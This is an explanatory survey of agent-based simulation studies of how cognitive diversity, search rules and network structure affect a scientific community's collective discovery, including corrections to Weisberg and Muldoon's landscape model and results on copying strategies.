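# Cognitive diversity and the reliability of collective scientific judgement: what agent-based models show

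## Background: diverse communities and simulated scientists

A scientific community has to divide its effort among rival approaches before anyone knows which is best. If all its members judge the same evidence in the same way, they may all pursue the approach that looks most promising at the start and leave a better one untested. Cognitive diversity, meaning differences in members' beliefs, methods, search rules or ways of weighing evidence, is one possible protection against this. But people who think differently may take longer to agree, and some of them will spend years on ideas that lead nowhere.

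The trade-off is hard to study in real science, because nobody can rerun the history of a field with a different mix of researchers. Many philosophers of science have therefore turned to agent-based models, computer simulations in which many individuals ("agents") follow set rules while the modeller observes how the whole group behaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), social scientists developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to study segregation and cooperation, and philosophers of science took it up from about 2007.

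The case for variety is much older. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a society which silences an unpopular opinion may be silencing the truth. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists share standards such as accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently, so reasonable people can back different theories at the same time. Paul Feyerabend thought that the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only when it is compared with an incompatible rival, as Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) recount in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* Helen Longino argued that critics with different values are more likely to spot the value-laden assumptions a community misses in its own work, as Rolin (2019) explains in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*. Philip Kitcher gave the subject a mathematical form in 1990, with a model of how researchers who want credit might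 divide their labour.

### What differs when researchers differ

These writers were praising different things. Kuhn's scientists differ in how they weigh evidence, Feyerabend's in the theories they defend, and Longino's critics in their values and often their social position. Modellers have added further kinds, and "diversity" can now refer to any of these:

| What varies | Meaning | How it might appear in a model |
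|---|---|---|
| Search rules | How a researcher picks the next approach to try | Some agents move towards approaches that others have tried, and some avoid them |
| Problem-solving methods | The techniques a researcher has for improving a solution | Each agent can make its own set of changes to a solution |
| Prior beliefs | How promising each theory seems at the outset | Agents start with different credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) |
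| Research practice | What people actually test | Agents run experiments on different theories |
| Evidence held | Which results a researcher has seen | Agents see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network |
| Social identity | Gender, nationality, ethnic group and the like | Agents belong to groups, and trust their own group more |

A result about one row need not hold for another. Everyone in a community could agree on which theory is most likely to be true, and the community could still benefit from having a few people work on the runner-up. That would be diversity of practice without diversity of belief. Social diversity, the last row, does not automatically bring cognitive diversity, as Rolin points out. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in psychology suggesting that members of uniform groups trust one another too readily and keep their doubts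 to themselves, so a socially mixed group could reason better even if its members thought alike.

Diverse evidence can be of little use if people do not share the right information. Hallgren and colleagues simulated sixteen agents choosing between two eighteenth-century theories of combustion. In one, a burning material gives off a substance called phlogiston, and in the other it takes up oxygen. Eight agents observed how much gas the material took up, for which both theories gave the same prediction. The other eight observed the change in its mass, for which the predictions differed. When all the agents shared only their predictions under each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen, although the evidence was no more diverse than before.

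### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration means trying options of unknown worth, and exploitation means using the option that now looks best. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argued that an organisation that only explores spends resources on experiments without gaining much from them, while one that only exploits can remain stuck with an inferior way of working. March expected most organisations to exploit too much, because the rewards come sooner and are more certain. Practice strengthens this tendency, because people get better at a familiar method with each success, and a superior method they haven't practised can then look worse.

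Modellers often express the trade-off as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different unknown rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Choosing between medical treatments can pose the same problem. Suppose one treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and another 55 per cent. A doctor may give up the better treatment if the first few patients on it happen to do badly, and will then collect no further evidence that could correct the mistake. A whole profession can do the same if its members all respond to the same unlucky results. The modellers' standard historical example is the long neglect of the bacterial explanation of peptic ulcers.

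### Landscapes and local peaks

Bandit problems are suited to modelling a choice between a few options. For problems with thousands of possible approaches, modellers borrow the idea of a landscape from evolutionary biology, where Sewall Wright introduced it in 1932. Each point in an epistemic landscape is a possible approach to a research problem, and its height represents the value of what that approach would yield. Researchers move across the landscape looking for higher points. A researcher who accepts only improvements will eventually reach a local peak, an approach better than all those near it, and stop there even if there is a much higher peak elsewhere. A landscape with many local peaks is called "rugged" and represents a hard problem.

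Ruggedness arises when the parts of a solution affect one another. In the NK landscape, a common version, a research strategy consists of N yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on K of the others. The strategy's value is the average of these N values. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, give the example of teams developing a drug, who must choose a screening method, an animal model, a trial design and so on. If K is 0, a team can find the better option for each decision separately and combine them, and the landscape has a single peak. As K grows, a change that improves the value of one decision is more likely to reduce the value of another.

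A trap can arise with only two decisions. Suppose a team can replace its screening method, its animal model, or both. Keeping both has a value of 0.6, replacing only the screening method 0.4, replacing only the animal model 0.3, and replacing both 0.9. A team that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.6. A team that can change both at once would move to 0.9, so whether a strategy is a trap depends on the searcher as well as on the problem.

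Landscapes can vary in ruggedness. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, used a ring of 2,000 points. In one version, every point had a random height between 1 and 100, so a good answer gave no clue to the quality of its neighbours. They then smoothed the ring so that nearby points had similar heights, which allowed skill on one problem to carry over to others of the same kind.

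### Running and reading a simulation

March's model of learning inside an organisation is small enough to describe in full. "Reality" is a list of 30 items, each either 1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every item (1, −1 or 0 for no opinion), and they start with random ones. The organisation also has an official code of beliefs, which starts with no opinion on anything. In each period two things happen:

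- Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's own, the person adopts the code's opinion with a fixed probability.
- The code moves towards the majority view among those people who are right about more items than it is, with a probability that depends on a second fixed number and on the size of the majority.

The process ends when everyone agrees with the code, rightly or wrongly, and the main result is the share of the 30 items that they have right. Since chance plays a part at every step, March ran each setting 80 times and averaged the results. On average, people who adopted the code's beliefs slowly ended up knowing more than people who adopted them quickly. The code is updated only from the beliefs of people who disagree with it, and fast learners come to agree with it before what they know has been added.

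The example also shows how much an outcome can depend on the modeller's assumptions. Nobody in March's organisation ever observes reality, so all improvement comes from sorting through the beliefs people held at the start. Losing variety therefore does more damage than it would in a community that could run new experiments.

Later studies follow the same procedure on a larger scale. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each of their settings 1,000 times, generated a new landscape for every run, and compared communities that differed in only one respect. An average from such a study describes how a type of community performs on a type of problem, but it can't be used to predict how a particular laboratory will do.

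A model also cannot show by itself that the mechanism operates in real science. Most of these models are deliberately simple and show only how something could happen. Modellers who want to claim more can compare their assumptions and results with data, or test whether a result holds under different numbers, different assumptions about the agents, or a different type of model. Many results hold only in part. Grim and colleagues found that a well-known result about diverse teams depended on how random the landscape was, and they advise against interpreting such findings too broadly.

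### What counts as success

Modellers judge a community by whether anyone in it finds the best option, by the average quality of its members' results, or by whether it reaches a correct consensus. The choice of measure can change which community looks better. Suppose ten teams search a landscape whose highest peak is worth 100. In a scattered community, one team finds that peak and the other nine stay at 50, so the average is only 55. In a united community, all ten settle on an approach worth 80, so the average is higher, but their consensus is wrong because none of them has found the peak.

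The appropriate measure depends on what the landscape represents. If its points are compatible projects, a field benefits from exploring many of them and has no need to agree. If they are rival answers to one question, a discovery does little good until other people accept it, and permanent disagreement is a kind of failure. In that situation a community needs what the philosopher Kevin Zollman calls transient diversity, a range of beliefs and practices that lasts long enough for the community to test the rival answers and then gives way to agreement.

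Faster early progress can also lead to worse final results, so evaluations based only on early results can be misleading. In some of their simulated communities, Fazelpour and colleagues gave the teams an AI tool that shared part of the best-performing team's strategy. Average quality rose faster in the first tenth of the run than it did without the tool. But when teams could explore 15 of their 20 decisions without help, communities with the tool frequently ended up behind those without it, because they had settled too soon.

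The same study shows why diversity should not be treated as a measure of success in its own right. Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity separately, by counting the decisions on which each pair of teams differed, and found that the tool reduced it by 25 per cent on average. Yet moderate use of the tool raised the final quality of the teams' work on problems where the tool's part of the strategy hardly depended on the rest, because the teams had become more alike by adopting better choices.

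### Good reasoners and good groups

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argued in *The Independence Thesis* that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and that a rational group can consist of irrational individuals. If so, advice on how a single scientist should reason does not settle how a community should work, or vice versa.

They proved versions of both claims for a bandit problem on a network. At each stage, every scientist chooses a theory to test and sees the outcomes of her own test and her neighbours' tests. Her method is good if the probability that she tests the best theory approaches 1 as inquiry goes on.

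Suppose a psychologist tests a theory at random with probability 1/n at stage n, and otherwise tests the one with the best record so far. Working alone, she eventually finds the best theory. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops retesting every theory, though she does so less and less often. Now suppose she makes fewer random tests when she can see more of other people's evidence. If she sees one colleague's results as well as her own, the probability falls to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only about 1.64, so she will make fewer than two random tests on average, even in an endless career. If her colleagues do the same, the group can drop the best theory after a few unlucky results and never return to it.

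The opposite case is a community of partisans. Each has a favourite theory, which she tests with probability 1/n, and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. A partisan working alone might fail to find the best theory, since she only ever tests her favourite and the current leader. But if every theory has a partisan somewhere in a connected network, someone always keeps testing the best one. Her neighbours see her results and gradually adopt the theory, and then their neighbours do.

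Mayo-Wilson and colleagues showed in the same paper that the thesis does not hold for every standard of good reasoning. Some methods lead a scientist to the best theory in any network, however badly her colleagues choose, and a group whose members all use such methods will find it too. Their standard also concerns only the long run, so a community could meet it and still take centuries to reach the right answer.

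Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt claims that people have found rational groups with irrational members in the real world. They discuss information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence, and argue that these are better understood as a form of cooperation. A similar doubt applies to the partisans. A scientist who knows that colleagues are pursuing the other theories has a good reason to pursue her own, and she seems irrational only if we judge her as if she worked alone.

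## Scientists who search by different rules

A community can safely choose between a few theories if each has a partisan who keeps testing it. When there are thousands of possible approaches, no community can assign someone to each, so much depends on how researchers decide what to try next. Some stay close to work that has already succeeded, while others deliberately avoid it. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled a community containing both kinds of researcher and concluded that a mixture is the best way to divide scientific work. That conclusion did not follow from their own numbers, and part of the evidence for it came from a programming mistake. Other researchers have since corrected and rebuilt the model, making it much clearer when a mixture of search rules helps.

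A mixed group has to beat the best uniform group to show that diversity itself is valuable. A weaker comparison can easily make the mixed group look good. Suppose a community of only type A scores 90, one of only type B scores 20, and a half-and-half community scores 70. The mixed community beats the average of the two uniform ones, which is 55, but anyone choosing the members would choose only type A.

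### Two hills on a grid

Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, or patches. The grid wraps around, so a scientist who walks off one edge reappears on the opposite one. Each patch represents one way of studying a topic, combining a research question, instruments, a method of analysis and background theories. The topic is about as narrow as that of a specialist conference. Most patches have a height of zero because research there would reveal nothing of interest, and the rest form two smooth hills.

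The scientists start at random places on the plain and can't see the hills from a distance. Each knows the height of her present patch and of the one before it. Two of the three types also learn about the eight patches around them, including which ones somebody has already visited, much as researchers learn from publications. In every cycle each scientist follows one of these rules:

- A control ignores everyone else. She moves forward one patch, and if she has gone uphill she takes another step. If she has gone downhill she returns and picks a new direction at random. If the height has not changed, she has a 2 per cent chance of moving off in a random direction.
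- A follower looks for neighbouring patches that someone has visited. If any of them is higher than her own, she moves to the highest. If none is higher, she moves to an unvisited neighbour, or stops if there isn't one. If nobody has visited any of the eight, she picks one at random.
- A maverick who has not just gone downhill moves to a random unvisited neighbour. If there are none, she moves to a higher neighbour, or stops if there isn't one. If she has gone downhill, she steps back and picks a new direction at random.

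Weisberg and Muldoon measured how often and how quickly a community found both peaks. They also measured what they called epistemic progress, the share of patches on the hills that at least one scientist had visited.

Mavericks did far better than controls or followers. Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 per cent of runs, taking 80 cycles on average. Groups of ten controls found both in 95 per cent of runs, but their median time was 2,553 cycles. No group of ten followers found both peaks, and groups of 200 did so in only 12 per cent of runs. In communities of 400, mavericks explored 90 per cent of the hills within 200 cycles, while controls explored 24 per cent in 500 cycles and followers stopped at 17 per cent.

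Weisberg and Muldoon then added ten mavericks to groups of followers. Progress rose from 7 to 15 per cent in a group with 100 followers, and from 17 to 28 per cent in a group with 400. They argued that the mavericks could not have produced all of this gain themselves. If the mavericks had, the gain should have been slightly smaller in the larger group, but it was 11 percentage points there and 8 in the smaller one. They inferred that the mavericks' trails had helped followers who were stuck.

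The evidence for this was weak even before anyone checked the program. In the same 500 cycles, ten mavericks with no followers explored 12 per cent of the hills, which is more than either gain. The mixed groups also did much worse than mavericks alone. Thoma pointed out in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015) that a community of pure mavericks beat every mixture by Weisberg and Muldoon's own measures.

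Weisberg and Muldoon's case for mixing mavericks and followers therefore depended on the further assumption that mavericks are more expensive, because they have to develop their own techniques and equipment while followers can borrow their colleagues'. That is plausible, but the model leaves out the cost of research, so the simulations could not show what balance would be best or whether the savings would justify having any followers. Thoma doubted that they would, since the followers discovered so little.

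### Two programming mistakes

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that Weisberg and Muldoon's controls were suspiciously slow. Ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, found both peaks in an average of 249 cycles, compared with 6,075 for the controls. Even scientists who walked in straight lines and ignored height needed only 1,855.

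Alexander and colleagues then inspected the original program and found mistakes in two of the three rules. Under the published rule, a control on the plain walks forward and occasionally changes direction, but in the program it stood still 98 per cent of the time.

The error in the followers' program was worse. Suppose a follower alone on the plain has just stepped onto a new patch. The patch she left now counts as visited and has the same height. Under the printed rule she would return only if it were higher, so she should move to an unvisited patch. But the program also sent followers to visited patches of equal height, so she would move back and forth between the two for the rest of the run. Only followers who started at the edge of a hill had much chance of climbing it, which explains why their successes were so rare and so quick.

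With the rules corrected, Alexander and colleagues obtained these results, which include two versions of a new "swarm" rule:

| Rule | Runs in which 10 scientists found both peaks | Average cycles for 100 scientists to find both | Share of hills explored by 100 scientists after 500 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 100% | 42 | 74% |
| Follower | 79% | 52 | 23% |
| Maverick | 75% | 54 | 37% |
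| Flocking swarm | 100% | 64 | 98% |
| Repulsing swarm | 100% | 41 | 99% |

The controls, who learn nothing from anyone, now performed best of the three original types. Mavericks did worse in these runs than in the original ones, where 100 of them had explored 55 per cent of the hills after 200 cycles. But 100 corrected controls explored 67 per cent in the same time, which is more than the mavericks explored, whichever figure for mavericks is right.

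The mavericks' supposed help to followers disappeared as well. In the original simulations, they had at most helped followers overcome a bug. Alexander and colleagues counted the discoveries of followers and mavericks separately. A hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the hills by themselves and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks joined them, so all of the community's gain came from the mavericks' own discoveries. The mavericks also found less when there were more followers. Fifty mavericks explored 19 per cent of the hills among 100 followers and 12 per cent among 400.

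According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018) found that small changes to the follower rule could improve its performance considerably.

### A uniform group that spreads out

The swarm rule comes from models of how fish and birds move in groups. A swarm scientist keeps moving and adjusts her direction to the scientists near her. In what Alexander and colleagues called a flocking swarm, she turns away if someone is too close in front of her and otherwise takes on the average direction of those around her. In a repulsing swarm, scientists only turn away from one another. In each cycle, a swarm scientist on a hill also has a chance (3 per cent in the flocking swarm and 1.5 per cent in the repulsing one) of guessing the direction of the nearest peak and taking a step towards it.

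The swarm has several advantages over mavericks. Mavericks avoid patches that anyone has ever visited, and a maverick surrounded by visited patches of equal height stops permanently. Swarm scientists avoid only the patches where others are now, so they don't get stuck in this way. Only they get occasional hints about the direction of a peak. They also keep walking after they reach a peak, while the other types stay there, so Alexander and colleagues warned against comparing the swarm's share of explored patches with that of the other types.

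Comparing the times needed to find both peaks is fairer and shows a smaller advantage. A hundred repulsing scientists took 41 cycles on average and a hundred mavericks took 54, but the controls took 42. In groups of ten, the repulsing swarm took longer than the mavericks did in their successful runs (151 cycles against 121), but it always found both peaks, while the mavericks failed in a quarter of their runs.

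The result matters mainly because every member of a swarm follows the same rule. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between scientists working on different projects and scientists choosing their projects in different ways, both of which people call a division of labour. Members of a swarm work on different projects even though they all choose them in the same way. Showing that a field benefits when its researchers spread out is therefore not enough to show that it needs different types of researcher.

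### When copying a colleague's improvement helps

Two smooth hills are an easy problem, so Alexander and colleagues also tried the more rugged NK landscape. In their version, a scientist accepts or rejects each of N propositions. The propositions are arranged in a ring, and the value of each choice also depends on the choices made about the K nearest propositions. For every possible combination of a choice and its K neighbours, the program draws a random value between 0 and 1. Each proposition therefore has eight possible values if K is 2, and 131,072 if K is 16.

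A scientist working alone picks one of her choices at random in each round, tries the opposite, and keeps the change if the value of her whole set of choices rises. Alexander and colleagues compared this with a community in which everyone adopted any change that worked for one member. On landscapes with 96 choices, copying changed the average final value by at most 0.02, whatever K was.

The earlier example of a team developing a drug shows why an improvement may not transfer. Suppose a team that has already switched to the new animal model also changes its screening method, and its score rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If a team with the old animal model copies that change, its score falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Copying a colleague's whole solution would avoid this mismatch, but it has other risks.

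Copying single changes worked much better on a more regular landscape, where the value of each choice was the share of nearby choices that matched it. With 96 choices and a K of 16, communities that copied took an average of about 215 rounds, compared with 989 for those that did not. The main benefit was speed, since copying raised the final value only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92.

These experiments show when social learning is useful by comparing communities in which everyone copies with communities in which nobody does. They do not test mixtures of the two, or show which landscape real science resembles, which Alexander and colleagues doubt we can know. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) makes a similar criticism and calls the design of such landscapes "essentially arbitrary and unconstrained". In *Argumentative Landscapes* (2020), Aydinonat,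 Reijula and Ylikoski defend a more modest use of the models as devices for making arguments, and hold that readers should assess the models as a family rather than one by one. On that view, a difference between two models' results is informative if we can trace it to a difference in their assumptions.

### Seeing and moving further

Thoma thought Weisberg and Muldoon had made their scientists implausibly foolish and short-sighted. Followers spent much of their time repeating other people's work, although only the first visit to a patch counted as a discovery. All the scientists could see only one patch away and move only one patch per cycle. If a cycle is about two months of work, Thoma argued, they would be unaware of research they could be doing themselves within four months.

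In her version nobody repeats a colleague's work if there is something new within reach. The community consists of two types:

- An explorer climbs hills when she is alone. When others have been nearby, she goes to the unvisited patch that is furthest from any patch they have visited.
- An extractor looks for the best patch that someone else has found nearby and goes to the unvisited patch closest to it. If nobody else has been nearby, she moves to an unvisited patch at random.

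"Nearby" means within a range that Thoma varied. This range set both how far scientists could see and how far they could move in one round. She measured success by the share of the landscape's total significance that the community had discovered, so high patches counted for more than low ones.

With a range of one patch, the mixture did not help. After 50 rounds, groups of 40 explorers had discovered 15 per cent of the total significance, compared with 8 per cent for groups with equal numbers of both types. The mixed groups moved very slightly ahead after 300 rounds, but by then 90 per cent of the work was done. At ranges of three or more, mixed groups did best, extractors alone came second and explorers alone came last. The advantage of mixing grew as the range increased to ten, the largest limited range that Thoma tested.

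Here a mixed group did better than either uniform group, and its results varied less. At a range of ten, the standard deviation of the results after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for a group with 40 per cent explorers.

Thoma argues that extractors can benefit from explorers only if they hear about them. When extractors see only adjacent patches, a successful explorer has to pass right beside them. To test whether the explorers' trails were blocking the extractors, Thoma let extractors jump over them, but mixing still did not help at short range. With unlimited range, extractors rushed to the higher hill as soon as someone found it and neglected the lower one. Overall progress was therefore slower than at medium range, although mixed groups still did best.

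In mixed groups at a range of ten, extractors were more than four times as productive as explorers, so a scientist who wanted to make as many important discoveries as possible would not choose to explore. Thoma suggests that fame and grants for novel work may make up the difference. Her result covers only these two rules on a smooth landscape. She did not test mixed groups against a uniform group that followed a third rule, and the swarm shows that a better rule may exist.

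### When exploration is slow and the ground is rough

Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, first added a penalty for exploration, which Weisberg and Muldoon had assumed but not modelled. A scientist who entered an unexplored patch had to wait ten time steps, so mavericks could enter only about twenty new patches in 200 steps, while followers on existing trails moved at full speed. An even mixture of mavericks and followers then reached high ground faster than mavericks alone. Mixtures of followers and controls did slightly better still, so the followers did not need companions who deliberately avoided other people's work. Pöyhönen also measured the average height of the scientists' positions instead of the share of patches explored. This mattered because the mavericks' rule is almost designed to maximise the number of patches explored.

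Pöyhönen then built a new model in which all the scientists can learn of each other's results. Fifty scientists walk across the landscape, and each keeps going in the same direction until she starts to go downhill. She then takes the height she would gain by joining each colleague and divides it by the distance to that colleague. If the highest ratio is above her personal threshold, she heads for that colleague. Otherwise she searches the patches around her for higher ground.

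A scientist on the plain whose colleague is 40 patches away at a height of 600 would gain an average of 15 units of height per step by joining him. A "social learner", with a threshold of about 1, would set off towards him, while an "individual learner", with a threshold of about 100, would ignore him. Because the route can lead downhill for a while, a social learner can leave a local peak where she would have stayed if searching alone.

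Research also uses up the landscape. In each step, a scientist collects a fixed fraction of the remaining height of her patch, which lowers the patch by that amount. A community that crowds onto one hill will exhaust it, so it needs to find the other. Pöyhönen measured success by how much of the total significance the community had collected.

On smooth ground the types hardly differed. When scientists collected 1 per cent of a patch's height in each step, individual learners had collected 40.5 per cent of the total after 400 steps, social learners 40.1 per cent, and a community with thresholds spread evenly between 1 and 100 had collected 41.1 per cent. Pöyhönen then added 200 small bumps, which created many low local peaks. The results now depended heavily on how quickly research used up a patch:

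| Share of a patch's height collected per step | Individual learners | Social learners | Thresholds spread from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 41.1% | 34.0% | 44.5% |

Individual learners often got stuck on the bumps. In the first two rows, the diverse community beat them but lost to the social learners. In the second row, it also beat the average of the two uniform groups, so that weaker comparison would have wrongly suggested a benefit from diversity. The diverse community came first only in the last row.

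On a landscape with 100 bumps, Pöyhönen replaced ten of the fifty social learners with individual learners. The mixed community did better than one made up entirely of either type, especially after 500 steps. Social learners on their own tend to gather on one hill and use it up, and then have no information about where the other hill is. With ten individual learners, someone has usually stayed on the neglected hill and can lead the others there. Raising the share of individual learners above 20 per cent made the community do worse, because too many scientists then got stuck on the bumps.

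On smooth landscapes, Thoma found a clear benefit from mixing search rules, while Pöyhönen found almost none. Their different assumptions could explain this. Thoma's scientists can jump several patches at once and count only new discoveries, whereas Pöyhönen's move at a steady speed and can gain from patches that others have already explored.

### Diversity or a better average?

The two uniform communities in Pöyhönen's mixing experiment were extremes. Everyone had a threshold of about 1 in one community and about 100 in the other. Replacing ten social learners with individual learners makes a community more diverse, but also more independent on average. A uniform community of moderately independent scientists might do just as well as the mixed one.

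Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, in *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, tested this possibility with an adapted version of Pöyhönen's model. They placed 40 scientists on a smaller grid with two equal peaks and an adjustable amount of noise (minor bumps and dips). In uniform groups, everyone had the same threshold for social learning. In diverse groups, the thresholds varied but had the same expected average as in the matching uniform group. Sulik and colleagues used five averages, from 0.1 for a conformist group to 0.9 for an independent one.

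The diverse and uniform groups performed almost equally well, but the average level of nonconformity made a difference on noisy landscapes. Groups with an average of 0.5 or more did better than conformist groups, which usually settled on one hill and missed the other. Sulik and colleagues concluded that earlier models had shown the value of moderate nonconformity, which a community can have without diversity.

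In Pöyhönen's model, a scientist reconsiders her direction as soon as she goes downhill at all. Sulik and colleagues then let their scientists continue through small losses, and called the largest loss they would accept in one step their tolerance for failure. This made little difference to uniform groups, but on noisy landscapes it greatly improved diverse groups whose average was conformist. When the average threshold is 0.1, their distribution gives about 60 per cent of scientists a threshold below the average and about one in 25 a threshold above 0.3. The group therefore consists mostly of strong conformists, with one or two much more independent members.

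Tolerance made diverse groups perform worse on landscapes with little noise, and slightly worse on noisy ones if their members were already independent on average. It helped when colleagues' positions were a poor guide to where the hills were and most members tended to follow their colleagues anyway.

Sulik and colleagues compared each diverse group with a uniform group that had the same average, which is the right way to separate the effect of diversity from that of the average. This comparison does not test whether a diverse group beats the best uniform group, whatever that group's average. Uniform groups of moderately independent scientists did well without any tolerance for failure, so a community that could make all its members moderately independent might not need a few unusual ones. Sulik and colleagues think the conformist case is the relevant one for humans, because people give so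 much weight to what others do.

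## Copying the best solution found so far

When researchers can see each other's results, the obvious strategy is to copy the best one. This makes sense for each researcher and, on an easy problem, for the group too. On a rugged landscape, it can bring everyone to the same local peak and leave nobody searching elsewhere for a higher one.

March's 1991 model already showed a version of this, since slow learners ended up knowing more than fast ones. March also tried replacing some members in each period with newcomers who held random beliefs. When everyone learned quickly, moderate turnover raised the organisation's knowledge. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the organisation's code already.

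### How fast a good solution spreads

David Lazer and Allan Friedman moved the problem onto an NK landscape in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), and much of the later work on copying builds on their simulation. Each agent starts with a random solution and can see the solutions and scores of her neighbours in a network. If any neighbour has a higher score, she copies the entire solution of the best one. Otherwise, she changes one randomly chosen decision in her own solution and keeps the change if her score rises. Lazer and Friedman compared a network in which all agents could see each other with one in which agents could see only those nearest to them.

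Suppose there are 100 agents and a solution consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, which gives just over a million possible solutions. In the fully connected network, one agent has the best starting solution, and the other 99 copy it in the first round. After that, all the agents test small changes to much the same solution. There are only 20 possible single changes, so if all 100 agents are working on the same solution, the chance that nobody tries a particular change in a given round is about 0.6 per cent. The group climbs quickly to a nearby peak and stays there, having looked at perhaps a few hundred of the million possibilities.

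If the same agents form a ring and each sees only her two neighbours, the best starting solution can move only one place in each direction per round, so it needs 50 rounds to reach the far side. Meanwhile, the agents there improve their own solutions. If one of them has already found a better solution than the one that reaches her, she keeps hers, and it begins to spread instead. The ring can therefore compare several peaks before it settles on one, while the connected group settles on whichever peak is near its best starting solution.

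Lazer and Friedman found that well-connected groups scored higher at first, but poorly connected groups scored higher in the end. Researchers in this field call a network "efficient" if information can cross it in a few steps, so the finding is often described as the paradox that inefficient networks solve hard problems better. The paradox disappears when the landscape has a single peak, because everyone eventually reaches it and does so sooner in an efficient network.

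### Changing what agents copy

Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied the best solution they could see. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, tested whether the result depended on that rule. In each round, each of their 100 agents looked at the solutions of three or nine of her contacts. In some groups she considered the highest-scoring solution in this sample, and in others the most common one. She adopted that solution only if it scored higher than her own, and otherwise tried a single change to her own. Barkoczi and Galesic ran both rules for 200 rounds on ten networks.

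On a rugged landscape, groups that copied the best member improved fastest but then got stuck on a single solution. Groups that copied the most common solution in a sample of three did better in the long run, whatever the network. The diameter of a network is the number of steps between the two members who are furthest apart. Groups with larger diameters scored higher when agents copied the best member (a correlation of 0.83) and lower when they copied the most common solution (−0.77). These correlations come from only ten networks, several of which had the same diameter.

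Conformists explore more because of how Barkoczi and Galesic defined the rule. At the start nearly everyone has a different solution, so a sample of three rarely contains two alike. When no solution in the sample is most common, the agent works alone for that round. Conformists therefore do most of their copying after some solution has already spread, and by then the group has tried many parts of the landscape. They also reject a popular solution that scores worse than their own, so the result doesn't apply to people who follow a majority without checking.

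Smaller samples worked better than larger ones under both rules. An agent who copies the best of three contacts will usually get a solution that is better than its own but not the best in the group, which slows the group's convergence on the leading solution. Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, built this effect into the copying rule. She simulated pairs of 100-agent communities with the same landscape, starting solutions and network. In one community, agents copied their best neighbour, and in the other they copied a random neighbour who was doing better than they were. Between rounds of copying, all agents worked alone.

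The community that copied the best was ahead early and reached agreement sooner, but the other usually finished with a higher score. Adding links to the network seriously harmed the first community's performance but harmed the second's very little. Wu thinks this makes her rule more practical than limiting contact between scientists, which critics have called unworkable. Her agents also never have to accept a worse solution than the one they hold.

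The random rule did better in every setting where agents copied every second round or less often, but its advantage was less reliable when they copied in every round. Wu explains why with a small example, to which I have added numbers. A community begins with solutions worth 40, 50 and 60. Small changes to the solution worth 50 lead to a peak worth 70, and small changes to the one worth 60 lead to a peak worth 80. If everyone copies the best solution, they all move to 60 and in time find 80. If they copy any better solution, they divide between 50 and 60. If the agents at 50 then find their peak first, those at 60 may leave for 70 before anyone has found 80. When agents work independently for a few rounds between copying, the community is more likely to find both peaks before comparing them.

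Wu points out that these results don't make a case for cognitive diversity, because everyone in her most successful community follows the same rule and chance sends them to different places. When she mixed the two kinds of agent, the community scored between the two uniform ones. The agents who copied the best solution did well in the early rounds and later benefited from what the others had found, so they had little reason to change.

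### Experiments with people

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), the best-known test with human players, contradicted Lazer and Friedman. It reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden landscape for the best payoff. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), in which language models played the same game, describes the design. In each of 15 rounds, every player chose a point on a two-dimensional map and saw its payoff, along with the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The experiments used eight networks, with the average distance between two players ranging from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Groups in networks with shorter average distances earned more, even on complex landscapes.

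Every player had three neighbours in all eight networks, so the experiment tested how quickly a discovery could travel through a group, not the effect of having more contacts. The slower networks also had little time to catch up in fifteen rounds, and Lazer and Friedman expected efficient networks to be ahead early on.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found the opposite with a different task. They divided 144 students into groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. In each of 72 tries, a player combined three ingredients and received a score. Certain combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible and could lead to another new ingredient. There were two such paths, A and B. A player who reached the third new ingredient on one path could go further only by combining it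 with the third from the other.

In half of the groups, players saw the results of all five other members after every try. The other groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 tries players saw only their partner's results. After that, each player visited another pair once, for three tries.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
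| Third ingredient on path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

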